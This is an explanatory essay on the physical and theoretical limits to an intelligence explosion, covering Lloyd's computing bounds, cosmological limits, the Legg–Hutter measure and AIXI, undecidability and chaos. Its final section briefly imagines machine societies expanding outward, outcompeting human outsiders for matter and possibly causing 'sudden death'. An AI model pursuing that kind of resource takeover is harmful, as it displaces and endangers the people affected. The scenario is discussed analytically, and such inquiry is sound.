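In 1981, Jacob Bekenstein derived the limit on storage from the physics of black holes. Entropy measures how much information it would take to describe a system completely, and a black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its surface. If a box dropped into a black hole held too much information for its size and energy, the black hole would gain less entropy than the box had. Total entropy would fall, contrary to the second law of thermodynamics.

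Apart from black holes, nothing known comes near the Bekenstein bound, which Moravec, in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, puts at about a megabyte for a hydrogen atom. A realistic estimate therefore has to start from how matter behaves. For his own estimates, Moravec prefers "conventional" physics, with one useful bit for every few atoms.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

The physicist Seth Lloyd made such an estimate in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) for a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its energy is mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among more logic gates doesn't change the total, because each gate then runs proportionally slower. An ordinary laptop of the same mass has the same energy but can't compute with it, since nearly all of it is in the mass of its atoms.

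Lloyd calculated the maximum memory by counting the states available to one kilogram's worth of energy in a litre. If that energy were released as radiation, it would have a temperature of about 590 million degrees and could hold 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Undiscovered particles would have little effect on this figure, because even 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would raise it only tenfold. Each bit would flip about 10^19 times a second. Lloyd compares the machine's contents to a thermonuclear explosion and says that the problem of packaging alone makes the limit unlikely to be reached.

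Heat is an even worse problem. The computer can shed the heat from correcting errors only through its surface, so fewer than about one operation in ten billion may go wrong. Even then, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. It would use up energy equivalent to its own mass in under a nanosecond. Any machine that had to last would have to run much more slowly.

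Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is a more useful upper limit for engineers. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and flipped it 10^15 times a second, about as fast as the forces between nuclei and electrons allow, the total would be 10^40 operations a second. Reading even 10^23 of those bits through a single channel carrying 10^12 bits a second would still take thousands of years.

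Lloyd also considered compressing the kilogram into a black hole, hundreds of billions of times smaller than a proton. The speed would stay at 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, because it depends only on energy, but the memory would shrink to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about five petabytes. In the one-litre machine, each bit flips about ten billion times while a signal crosses from one side to the other, so most of the work has to be done in parallel. In the black hole, the parts can work together because a signal travels around the surface in about the time one bit takes to flip.

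A one-kilogram black hole evaporates in about 10^-19 seconds, which is enough time for about 10^32 operations. It is unclear whether anyone could program one. Reilly and Lloyd point out that a black hole performs many more operations than it can store bits, so it has room for its errors only if they are extremely rare, fewer than about one in 10^15 operations for a one-kilogram black hole. The answer would come out scrambled in the black hole's radiation, and decoding it may be an intractable computation. Reilly and Lloyd find it hard to imagine how to do this even in principle.

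### How the speed of light limits size

A larger computer can do more in total, but signals take longer to travel between its parts. In a 1999 paper, *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg explored the consequences for planet-sized computers, which enthusiasts called Jupiter brains. In one of his designs, a 9,000-kilometre sphere, the processors and memory fill only the outer 1.35 kilometres, and nearly all the rest is optical cabling.

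In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time one of its parts takes to complete a step. A signal crosses a chip in about 0.3 nanoseconds, and each step takes about a nanosecond. A signal takes up to 100 milliseconds to cross the human brain, and each neuron fires at most about once every 10 milliseconds. In both cases a signal crosses the system within about ten steps, so the system can act as a unit.

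Light takes about 0.04 seconds to cross an Earth-sized computer. If the computer's parts run on nanosecond steps, each completes 40 million steps in the time a signal takes to arrive from the far side. Such a computer would behave more like a civilization than a single mind. Its designers could instead run the whole at 25 steps a second, with fast local groups inside slower regional ones. The computer could then be about as unified and as slow as a human brain.

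Cooling also favours size over speed, because a machine produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, somewhat less than today's chips might produce if stacked solidly, a sphere radiating at 3,600 kelvin can be at most 29 centimetres in radius before it melts. With logic made from quantum dots, tiny traps for single electrons, the radius could be 470 metres.

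Sandberg estimates that slowing reversible logic to 3% of full speed cuts its heat a thousandfold, which allows a computer with a radius of 470 kilometres. This computer has a billion times the volume of the full-speed one and does about 30 million times as much computing in total. The most computation therefore comes from a large, cool, slow machine, whereas recursive self-improvement at ever greater speed needs a small one.

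### Which limit Solomonoff's series reaches first

These numbers show where Solomonoff's four-year series, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, would break down. The calculation assumes that the series starts with computers that perform 10^15 operations a second per kilogram. The machine is 10 centimetres across, so light takes 0.33 nanoseconds to cross it.

| Doubling | Time it would take | Operations a second per kilogram at its end | Limit it would break |
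|---|---|---|---|
| 11th | 17 hours | 2 × 10^18 | One day per doubling, if that is the shortest possible |
| 59th | 0.22 nanoseconds | 6 × 10^32 | Light's crossing of the machine |
| 84th | 7 × 10^-18 seconds | 2 × 10^40 | Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter |
| 119th | 2 × 10^-28 seconds | 7 × 10^50 | Lloyd's ceiling |

An improvement worked out in one part of the machine can't affect the other side until a signal has crossed. From the 59th doubling on, each doubling is too short for a signal to cross. At that point the machine is still about 2 × 10^18 times slower than Lloyd's ceiling, so signal delay limits it well before energy does. This result doesn't depend much on the assumptions. Starting with computers a thousand times slower would delay reaching Lloyd's ceiling by ten doublings but wouldn't change the crossing-time limit. Shrinking the machine helps a little, but to keep up with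 the 119th doubling it would have to be about 30,000 times smaller than a proton.

From there, growth would become exponential, as it would with any floor under the generation time. If every further doubling took one crossing time, the machine would reach Lloyd's ceiling in another 20 nanoseconds. With a floor of one day, it would need about 109 days. Lloyd's ceiling therefore limits how far capability rises. A more realistic floor would have to include the time needed to design, build and test hardware, and it would take effect within the first few doublings.

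### The accelerating universe

Lloyd's limit is per kilogram, so a civilization could always compute more by adding matter. Hutter calls this an outward explosion, as opposed to an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers. The speed of light limits outward growth, because even a sphere expanding at light speed grows in volume only as the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. If matter were spread evenly, such a sphere could double its contents every 18 months only until its radius reached about six light-years.

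The expansion of the universe also limits computation in the very long run. Distant galaxies are receding faster and faster, which cosmologists attribute to dark energy, and those beyond a certain distance can never be reached. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), calculated how much one civilization could ever compute if dark energy stays constant.

They imagined self-copying machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn all the matter they meet into radiation, and beam it home. A beam can get back only from less than halfway to the horizon, a region with an eighth of the volume. The expansion of space stretches the light on its way, so on average an eighth of its energy arrives. The civilization therefore collects a sixty-fourth of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. Constant dark energy fills space with a faint glow at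 about 3 × 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero, and keeping a computer colder than that would take energy. Dividing the collected energy by the Landauer limit at this temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits. If the machines instead computed where they were and sent back only the results, the total would be about a sixth as large.

From this figure, Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, cannot last more than 600 years for any civilization. Simple doubling gives the same answer. It takes about 399 doublings to get from a single bit to 1.35 × 10^120, or just under 600 years at 18 months each. If we start from the 10^21 operations a second that Reilly and Lloyd give for all the world's electronic computers, and count each operation as one bit, the limit is about 450 years away.

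But neither figure is a realistic date for the end of growth, because light travels only 600 light-years in 600 years and much of the matter in the calculation is billions of light-years away. Exponential growth would have to stop long before anyone could collect that matter. Lloyd estimated that Moore's law would take a laptop of his day to the limit for a one-kilogram computer in about 250 years, and he thought the law was highly unlikely to hold that long.

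The assumption that dark energy is constant has become less certain. In 2024 and 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a galaxy survey in Arizona, reported hints that dark energy has been weakening, though the evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery. If dark energy eventually fades away, the lowest temperature keeps falling and the figure of 10^120 bits no longer holds.

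The 600-year figure would change much less, because exponential growth quickly uses up extra resources. A limit a billion billion times higher would allow another 60 doublings, or 90 years. If dark energy grew stronger instead, Krauss and Starkman's limit would be much lower.

Krauss and Starkman had already considered fading dark energy in an earlier paper, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999). They argue there that a civilization can collect only a finite amount of energy in any universe that expands forever, even if an infinite amount eventually comes into view. Matter thins out as space expands, so the civilization would have to gather it from ever larger volumes. Gravity could pull matter in from the greatest distance, but on large enough scales the expansion overcomes the pull of any object. Collecting radiation fails for a similar reason. Over all future time, a detector of fixed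 size would receive only a finite number of photons left over from the Big Bang.

### Dyson's hibernation

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a finite supply of energy could support infinitely many thoughts. He assumed that a mind could be rebuilt to run at any temperature, with its speed proportional to the temperature. At half the temperature, a thought would take twice as long and use half the energy, so a civilization that kept cooling could go on thinking without using up its supply.

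As a mind cools, the heat it produces falls with the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate away falls with the cube, so below some temperature it would overheat. Dyson proposed that the mind hibernate for a growing share of the time and radiate heat whether awake or asleep.

For example, if the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall as t^-0.4, where t is time, the rate of thinking falls as t^-0.8 and the rate of energy use falls as t^-1.2. Over all future time, the total amount of thinking is then infinite, but the total energy used is finite.

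With constant dark energy the scheme fails, because the mind can't cool below the temperature of the horizon's radiation. Krauss and Starkman think it also fails in every other expanding universe. The sleepers need an alarm clock to wake them, and it either uses energy while it waits or eventually breaks with nobody awake to repair it. They think reversible computing doesn't solve the problem, because a mind with a finite memory must either erase old contents to take in anything new or keep repeating the same finite set of states.

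This last argument seems stronger to me than the one about alarm clocks, which is partly about engineering.

 

Even if hibernation worked, it would not produce a singularity, since the infinite thinking would take an infinite time.

### Infinitely many steps before a definite date

The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, holds that physics places no limits on progress and that knowledge will become "literally infinite" by the end of time. The mechanism he proposed in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) requires the universe to stop expanding and collapse. If it collapses faster in some directions than in others, temperature differences appear, which can supply energy that grows without limit as the end approaches. Distances also shrink, so signals take less and less time to cross the universe. An infinite number of operations could then fit into the finite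 time left.

This would be a finite-time singularity in the strict sense, and it would avoid both the energy ceiling and the crossing-time floor. But the universe shows no sign of collapsing. In 1999, Krauss and Starkman already considered the evidence for endless expansion overwhelming. Weakening dark energy would not by itself cause a collapse, because a universe without overall curvature keeps expanding unless its dark energy becomes negative.

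Mathematicians have also studied machines that perform infinitely many steps in a finite time without relying on cosmology. If a machine's first step took one second and each later step took half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's series, it would finish them all in two seconds. It could settle questions that no ordinary computer can, such as whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Such a machine is logically possible, but known physics would quickly stop a one-kilogram version. Its 145th step would be shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, at which current theories of space and time stop being reliable. If each step is a complete change of state, the Margolus–Levitin bound implies that the 170th would need more energy than the machine contains.

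In some solutions of the equations of general relativity, a traveller who falls into a rotating black hole could receive signals from the whole infinite future of a computer left outside, within a finite time on the traveller's clock. The computer runs at an ordinary speed, so it stays within the physical limits on computing speed. But it has to run for ever, which again requires endless energy, and the energy of its signals would grow without limit as they reached the traveller. The signals would probably destroy both the traveller and the region of space that makes the arrangement possible.

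### Undiscovered physics

All these bounds come from theories that physicists know to be incomplete. In a 1997 mailing-list exchange about constraints on the singularity, Yudkowsky challenged readers to name any physical limit on superhuman minds that he could not "shoot down". Sandberg replied that the exercise was worthwhile only if it was restricted to known physics or likely extensions of it. Otherwise Yudkowsky could dismiss any limit by invoking imaginary physics such as "unobtainium" or "the pink unicorn force".

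Two years later Yudkowsky proposed the "Fractal Tardis Brain", named after the time machine in *Doctor Who* that is bigger on the inside. Planet-sized computers would sit in folded pockets of space and communicate with one another, which would get around the black-hole limit on density. He admitted he didn't know whether physics would allow the larger versions. Krauss and Starkman mention a similar workaround, in which a civilization creates new universes and moves information into them, but they call it vastly more speculative than anything else they discuss.

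Sandberg's rule is sensible for forecasting, but it can't show that the present ceilings are final. A physicist in 1900 would have put the energy available from a kilogram of coal at about 3 × 10^7 joules, the heat from burning it. Einstein's 1905 formula raised that figure three billionfold. Another discovery of that size is possible, and it would raise Lloyd's ceiling by about 32 doublings.

For a true singularity to occur, new physics would have to remove all limits on energy and memory, not just raise them, and also remove any minimum generation time.

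## Theory of intelligence: whether unlimited computing would give unlimited intelligence

Even if new physics removed every limit on computing speed and memory, a computer would play noughts and crosses no better than a careful child, because the game has a perfect strategy that a child can learn. Hutter observes that in a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, nobody could behave more intelligently than a player who follows this strategy.

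A perfect strategy for chess is to follow every line of play to the end of the game and choose the move with the best result. Nobody can do this, because there are far too many lines. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. More computing keeps improving a chess program, but only until it plays perfectly. Whether intelligence in general has a maximum like this depends on how we define intelligence.

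### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. In their formal version, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward, which is a number. An environment can be any game, puzzle or job that a computer program can describe, including ones that involve chance. The agent doesn't know which environment it faces, so it has to learn from the responses. Its rewards over all time can add up to at most 1. The agent's score is

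Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is about a thousandth at 10 bits and about a millionth at 20.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers, but then gives 58. That answer fits the evidence just as well, but it would be wrong on an IQ test.

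The measure gives higher scores to agents that can do many different things. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it could only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well.

No agent can score more than 1, because the reward in each environment is at most 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. AIXI, an agent that Hutter first described in 2000, gets the highest score. At every step, it takes all the computable environments that fit its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Even AIXI scores below 1, because some environments never give any reward, whatever the agent does (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*).

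AIXI is the best agent only on average. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note, except in the 13th round, when the stranger shoots anyone who says yes. An intelligent player has learned to say yes by then and is shot, while a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive.

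No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. But Leike and Hutter prove that ordinary programs can come as close to its score as anyone likes. Their version of the measure gives distant rewards very little weight, so a program could get close by storing a table of AIXI's actions for a limited number of early steps. The table would be enormous, but it shows that unlimited computing could bring a program's score on this measure ever closer to a fixed maximum. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the measure as a continuum with AIXI at the far end, beyond superintelligence.

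Getting close to the maximum also takes the right program. According to Hutter, some search and planning programs become perfect with unlimited computing, but on realistic learning problems many programs level off below the best possible performance. Ord has a similar worry about current AI. Much of its recent progress comes from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and even with unlimited computing, a system trained this way might still do poorly at work that nobody knows how to mark.

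The computer scientist Toby Walsh is even more sceptical about speed. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) adapts Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog and says he thinks it would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy (2017) replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* that nobody has done the experiment. He points out that Intel's 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran faster. Speed can therefore add an ability, at least when a suitable program already exists.

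### Infinities that come from the scale

Changing the scale of a score that has a maximum can still produce a mathematical singularity. In Hutter's example, a chess program's skill, I, rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. The table uses an assumed period of one year and adds a second scale, 1/(1 − I).

| Fraction of the year elapsed | Skill, I | 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
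| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Both columns describe the same program making the same moves. On the first scale, going from 0.001 to 0.002 is as big an improvement as going from 0.998 to 0.999. On the second, the first of these improvements adds about 0.001 and the other adds 500. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible and doubts that the infinity on the second would mean a real intelligence explosion.

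Ord borrows a distinction from physics to explain such cases. A coordinate singularity is an infinity that disappears when we measure the same thing differently, while an essential singularity remains however we measure it. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity, unlike the one at the black hole's centre, came from his choice of coordinates.

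Ord's AI example uses mean time between failures, a measure engineers apply to machines. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails once in every 100 tasks on average. At 99.9% it fails once in 1,000, and at 100% it never fails, so the time between failures is infinite. This is the formula 1/(1 − I) again, with I as the share of tasks done correctly. A system could reach this infinity, since nothing prevents perfect performance on a limited set of tasks.

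Ord thinks the same caution applies to the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress published by the research organisation METR. The time horizon estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer task in the test, however long they were, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

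Other changes of scale alter the shape of growth but can't create or remove an infinity. Elo ratings in chess are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so steady growth in Elo is exponential growth in odds. Walsh objects that exponential growth in intelligence is only linear on a logarithmic scale. But a true singularity would appear on both scales, because if a quantity passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm.

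Anyone who predicts infinite intelligence needs to say what an infinitely intelligent system could do. On the Legg–Hutter measure, it could do what AIXI, the highest-scoring agent, does. Rescaling the measure could make AIXI's score infinite, but no agent would score higher.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. The Legg–Hutter measure uses the language of a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice of machine matters little for measuring complexity, because a program that translates one language into another adds only a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

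Leike and Hutter show that the effect can be arbitrarily large. In their example world, an agent whose first action is to go left gets full reward forever, and one that goes right gets none. They construct a reference machine that gives this world 99.9% of the weight. Any agent that starts by going left then scores above 0.999, and any agent that starts by going right scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. This includes an AIXI built for a different reference machine, if it happens to go right.

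Learning doesn't help, because the agent gets only one first action. The paper also proves that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score as close to the maximum as desired, and concludes that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

The machines in these proofs are contrived, so an obvious remedy is to require a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but his method did not produce an answer. Requiring short translations to and from a standard machine still leaves open which machine should be the standard.

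*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also criticizes the weighting, because environments of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex. A single 100-bit environment has a weight of about 8 × 10^-31, so excelling at one complicated human job would barely raise a machine's score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

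Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, considers it a mistake to rate the intelligence of software alone, because what software does depends on the hardware that runs it. He proposes measuring how well a system can generalise given its particular physical form, and this measure also has an upper bound.

These objections are serious for anyone who wants to rank agents, but they don't remove the upper limit on the agents' scores. If no environment gives a reward above 1, no weighted average of the rewards can exceed 1. Changing the weights changes which agent scores highest and how far behind the others are.

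### Problems that more computing does not solve

Some questions have no general method of solution. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself stop. The second program would then run for ever if the prediction was that it stops, and stop if the prediction was that it runs for ever, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

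Walsh counts undecidable problems like this among the limits that no growth in performance can remove. Yampolskiy agrees, but replies that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve them. Undecidable problems need not stop self-improvement either. The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* explains that a program allowed to answer "don't know" can be right about many other programs, and that an AI system needs to analyse only the programs it is working on.

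Other problems are solvable but take too long. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in chess, extended to boards of any size, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. Suppose a problem of size n takes 2^n steps. Doubling a computer's speed then adds just one to the largest n it can solve in a given time. In a year, a computer that performs 10^15 operations a second can solve the problem up to size 74. A one-kilogram computer at Lloyd's limit, which is more than 10^35 times faster, can solve it up to size 193.

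Infinite computing would remove this obstacle, but even an enormous finite amount would barely reduce it. Walsh concedes that such proofs usually concern the worst case and that AI relies on shortcuts that often work, though he expects the shortcuts to have limits too. In chess, such shortcuts let programs beat every human player without searching anywhere near all the possible lines of play.

Even with unlimited computing, a prediction can fail because the measurements are too imprecise. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present state grow exponentially. In pinball, an example used by the research group AI Impacts, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks on the table after 12 bounces. Measuring the position five times more precisely would make one more bounce predictable,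 and measuring it a million times more precisely would add eight or nine.

The computer scientist Curry Guinn ran similar calculations for *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020). In one of them, an object starts at 0.5 metres, and every second its new position is the square of the old one minus 1.9. If the starting position is wrong by the width of an atom, predictions hold for 49 seconds. Measuring it a million times more precisely extends this to 74 seconds. Even measuring down to the Planck length, which Guinn treats as the smallest measurable distance, extends the forecast only about threefold. He also cites research that puts the limit for local weather forecasts at 15 or 16 days, however good the data.

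Another forum post, *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, accepts that chaos limits prediction but argues that this wouldn't stop an AI system from outsmarting humanity, since people face the same limits. Controlling a system also requires less foresight than predicting it. For example, a pinball player can't predict the twentieth bounce but can keep the ball in play by reacting to each one.

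Ord notes that some games are lost from the start for one player. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 20, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The second player can always win by leaving a multiple of four after each turn. A superintelligence that went first would lose to a child who knew this rule.

Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, because some facts don't follow from what it already knows. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time takes roughly 10,000 tosses, and thinking longer about the first hundred can't replace the rest. Hutter points out that if an agent thinks faster but its surroundings don't speed up, it can reflect longer on each observation but receives less new information per hour of its own time. He suspects that limited information limits how much an agent can do.

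The theory behind AIXI contains a version of this limit. Its ideal method for predicting a sequence has unlimited computing, and the number of mistakes it makes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. This guarantees few mistakes in a simple world but allows billions in a world whose rules take a billion bits to write down.

### How far the ceiling is above people

Walsh suspects that limits like these will prevent runaway growth. He suggests that intelligence may also have limits that emerge from its own complexity, in addition to those from physics. He compares them to Dunbar's number, an estimate from primate brain sizes that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to think that humans are at or near such a limit, but little reason to think that it must be far above them. Although he doubts that growth will be exponential, in 2016 he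 expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years.

Yampolskiy accepts that intelligence has limits but replies that they may be too far away to matter in practice. Progress could then look like an explosion to people even though it would eventually stop. The two sides disagree about how far away the limits are, but neither gives an estimate.

The theorems don't supply an estimate either, since undecidability and chaos affect people and machines alike. The Legg–Hutter measure doesn't supply one because nobody knows how a human would score on it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) warn that because the measure is incomputable, building a practical test from it isn't straightforward. A person's score would also depend on the choice of reference machine. If human behaviour is computable, as Hutter assumes, the proof about agents that do nothing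 applies to people too, and some reference machine places them just below the maximum.

The distance between human performance and the limit is easier to judge for single tasks, and it varies widely. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly. Weather forecasters, with the help of computers, can make useful predictions about ten days ahead, which is well over half the limit Guinn cites. The best human chess players are far below the limit, since machines play much better than they do.

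Guinn comes closest to arguing that the limit on general intelligence is near the human level. He argues that the purpose of intelligence is to predict and plan, and that huge increases in computing bring only small gains in both. To test this for planning, he had the chess program Stockfish choose moves in 100 half-finished games. Once it was examining about 500,000 positions per move, each further doubling of that number changed its choice only about 5% of the time. Guinn concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than humans.

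Guinn's results show that returns diminish, but not that humans have already reached the point where more computing adds little. The 49-second forecast in his equation requires faultless arithmetic and measurements accurate to the width of an atom, which no unaided person can manage. His chess experiment measured good play against a deeper search by the same program, Stockfish, so it could not reveal moves that Stockfish misjudges at any depth. He notes that AlphaZero, which chooses moves with a neural network, beat Stockfish decisively. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) starts from research on human expertise and also finds limits to prediction, but concludes that AI could improve substantially on people.

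Dogs are more intelligent than worms and people are more intelligent than dogs, in ways that go beyond speed, and Hutter sees no good argument that this progression stops near us. But he also notes that behaviour that seemed irrational often turns out to be sensible when we identify the right goal. So although he doubts it, he can't rule out that people are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals.

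An intelligence explosion could also stop well below the theoretical maximum, and different explosions could stop at different levels. Ord lists several lower limits, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the available training data. Training data seems the most likely to keep machines near the human level in some skills, because people have never written down much of what they know how to do.

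Walsh thinks growth in AI's intelligence may level off on its own, for example if each generation improves by half as much as the one before. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … But that sum passes 20 only after about 270 million terms, so growth would hardly be explosive unless the generations became much shorter.

Walsh also objected that being good at a task is different from being able to improve one's own intelligence. He wrote that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech but had not improved deep learning itself. That example is now out of date. Ord mentions AI systems that have found faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in neural networks, and have helped write the code for new AI systems.

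If the ceiling is close, small differences below it could still matter a great deal. Hutter suggests that among agents near the maximum, a tiny advantage in score might decide which survives or holds power. Guinn estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games.

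## Thought experiments: what an outside observer and a participant would see

In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people who have skipped over long stretches of time find that everyone else has gone from Earth, perhaps through a singularity or an alien invasion. SF Encyclopedia's entry *Vinge, Vernor* likens the planet to an abandoned playground. Hutter argues for a less dramatic disappearance, in which the machines stay where they are. Outsiders can still measure the hardware's physical properties, but he doubts they could connect those measurements with intelligence.

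### Watching an inward explosion

Hutter begins with factories. Robots build the computers, and the insiders, software minds running on them, design better computers and better robots. Human outsiders contribute less and less, until they can only watch a massive transformation of matter that they don't understand. In an inward explosion the amount of matter stays fixed, and the outsiders' view of the society inside it gets worse in stages:

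1. Events inside become too fast to follow live, so outsiders record them and replay them in slow motion.
2. The replays fall further and further behind.
3. Events become too fast for the recording equipment, and outsiders can measure only coarse properties, such as heat and statistical averages.

Suppose the insiders live a million times faster than people. Replaying one second of their history at human pace would then take 11.6 days, and replaying an hour would take 114 years. Someone who watched day and night for 40 years would see the first 21 minutes.

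Storage would also become a problem. If a usable record of one insider needs as much data as high-definition video, about 5 megabits per second of the insider's time, a millionfold speed-up raises this to 5 terabits per second of outside time, or about 54 petabytes a day for each insider. Outsiders could keep up for longer by borrowing the insiders' technology, but they would need a large share of the matter that the insiders want for computing.

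Outsiders fall further behind the longer the insiders run fast. In Solomonoff's four-year series, the insiders' speed doubles every two years of their own time, so they live through only 40 years before reaching a millionfold speed-up. The table follows an outsider who watches continuously from the beginning and replays everything at human pace. In the last row, speed has stopped increasing after the 20th doubling.

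| Doublings so far | Insiders' speed (human = 1) | Years elapsed outside | Years lived inside | Years left to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.9 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4.0 | 20 | 16 |
| 20 | 1 million | 4.0 | 40 | 36 |
| 20, one day later | 1 million | 4.0 | 2,900 | 2,900 |

If the doublings never stopped, the outsider would have an infinite amount left to watch at the four-year mark. A ceiling on speed keeps the backlog finite on every date, but the backlog still grows by almost 2,900 years a day. The outsider can catch up only if the insiders slow down or stop.

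Signal delay gives a rough idea of what the limit on how fast a machine could think might be. Light crosses a ten-centimetre machine in about a 300-millionth of the time a signal can take to cross the human brain. If the machine needed as many crossings per thought as a brain does, it could think at most about 300 million times faster. Each second of its thinking would take nine and a half years to replay at human speed. A smaller machine could be faster still.

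But outsiders don't have to watch everything. Historians cover centuries in a book by leaving most things out. Outsiders could also share the work. If a million viewers each took a different second, together they could see everything one insider did, about 12 days late, although each would know only a small part of it.

Replaying a recording in slow motion also doesn't guarantee that outsiders would understand it. Hutter thinks they would if intelligence has an upper limit and people are not too far below it, but he considers it unlikely that people are that close.

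### Outward explosions

An outward explosion turns more and more matter into computers of fixed efficiency. Hutter expects outsiders to compete with the machines for resources, lose, and flee. Escape would work only for a while, because the expansion could eventually approach the speed of light.

Outsiders couldn't miss an expansion that reached them, but they might get little warning. If it started 100 light-years away and travelled at 99% of the speed of light, it would arrive only about a year after the light from its beginning. In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators including Hutter, the philosopher David Chalmers expects either a brief period of interaction with outsiders or sudden death.

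In a blog post, *Hutter on Singularity*, Hanson doubts that the displacement has to be quick. Farmers displaced foragers from usable land quickly, but industry has needed much less land, and farming can survive while an industrial economy doubles many times. An economy of machines that needed little land might similarly let older ways of living continue for a long time.

He also disputes the idea that understanding would suddenly become impossible. Foragers found farming societies harder to understand the faster those societies changed, and farmers had the same trouble with industrial cities, but neither group met a sharp boundary. This is good evidence about the early part of an explosion but weaker evidence about the later part, because foragers, farmers and factory workers all had brains that ran at the same speed.

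Hutter notes that computing today is growing both inward and outward, because people are building faster computers and also more of them. Imagining a purely inward explosion helps isolate the effect of speed, but a real one would probably involve some construction that outsiders could see.

### What insiders would notice

Insiders might not notice the explosion either. If their minds and surroundings speed up by the same factor, they can detect the change only by looking at the outside world, which seems to slow down. Outsiders would look slower, Hutter writes, "but not dumber". If computing power grew hyperbolically, with no limit, an endless future inside would fit into a finite time outside, and insiders would see the outside universe gradually come to a halt.

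Chalmers accepts that insiders might not detect a perfectly uniform speed-up, but he expects real ones to be uneven. Some processes would probably keep their old speed, and insiders could compare themselves with these. Better algorithms would also change how insiders think, and they could notice that change even while everything was speeding up.

At a millionfold speed-up, the unevenness would be obvious. Light takes about 19 thousandths of a second to cross the Atlantic, which is more than five hours of an insider's time. If a factory took a week to make the next computer chips, the insiders would wait 19,000 years for them. A society that needs new hardware from outside to speed up could not ignore such delays.

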